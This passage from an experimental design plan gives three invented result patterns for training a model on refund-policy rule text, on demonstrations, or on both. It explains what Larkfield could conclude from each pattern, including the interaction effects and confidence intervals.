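The table shows three invented sets of results on the main measure, in percent of held-out pairs passed.

| Pattern | Neither (Y₀₀) | Rule text (Y₁₀) | Demonstrations (Y₀₁) | Both (Y₁₁) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate gains | 10 | 25 | 35 | 50 | 0 |
| Joint gain | 10 | 10 | 35 | 50 | +15 |
| Overlap | 10 | 30 | 35 | 38 | −17 |

If the standard deviation between runs were 10 points, the 95 percent confidence interval would be about ±8 points for a difference between two cells and about ±12 points for the interaction.

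If the gains are separate, Larkfield can conclude that the model learned something about the held-out clauses from the rule text that it didn't learn from the demonstrations, and that adding the text is worthwhile. It can't conclude that the demonstrations helped the model use the text, because the text added 15 points with or without them.

A joint gain would mean that the rule text helps only in combination with demonstrations. The demonstrations may have taught the model to act on rules it had only read, as worked examples did with the invented functions in Cook and colleagues' work. Or the model may just have needed practice with refund chats before it could use anything it had read. To find out which, Larkfield could train another arm on its own rule text and demonstrations of a different shop's refund policy. If that arm also reached about 50 percent, practice would be enough to explain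 the gain.

In the overlap pattern, the rule text works by itself but adds only 3 points to the demonstrations. Larkfield could conclude that rule text is a poor substitute for demonstrating the missing clauses, at least in this mixture and at this budget, but not that it adds nothing, because the confidence interval reaches 11 points. The models that saw both kinds of data might have forgotten the held-out clauses, or might remember them without applying them. Asking those models what the clauses require would help distinguish these explanations.
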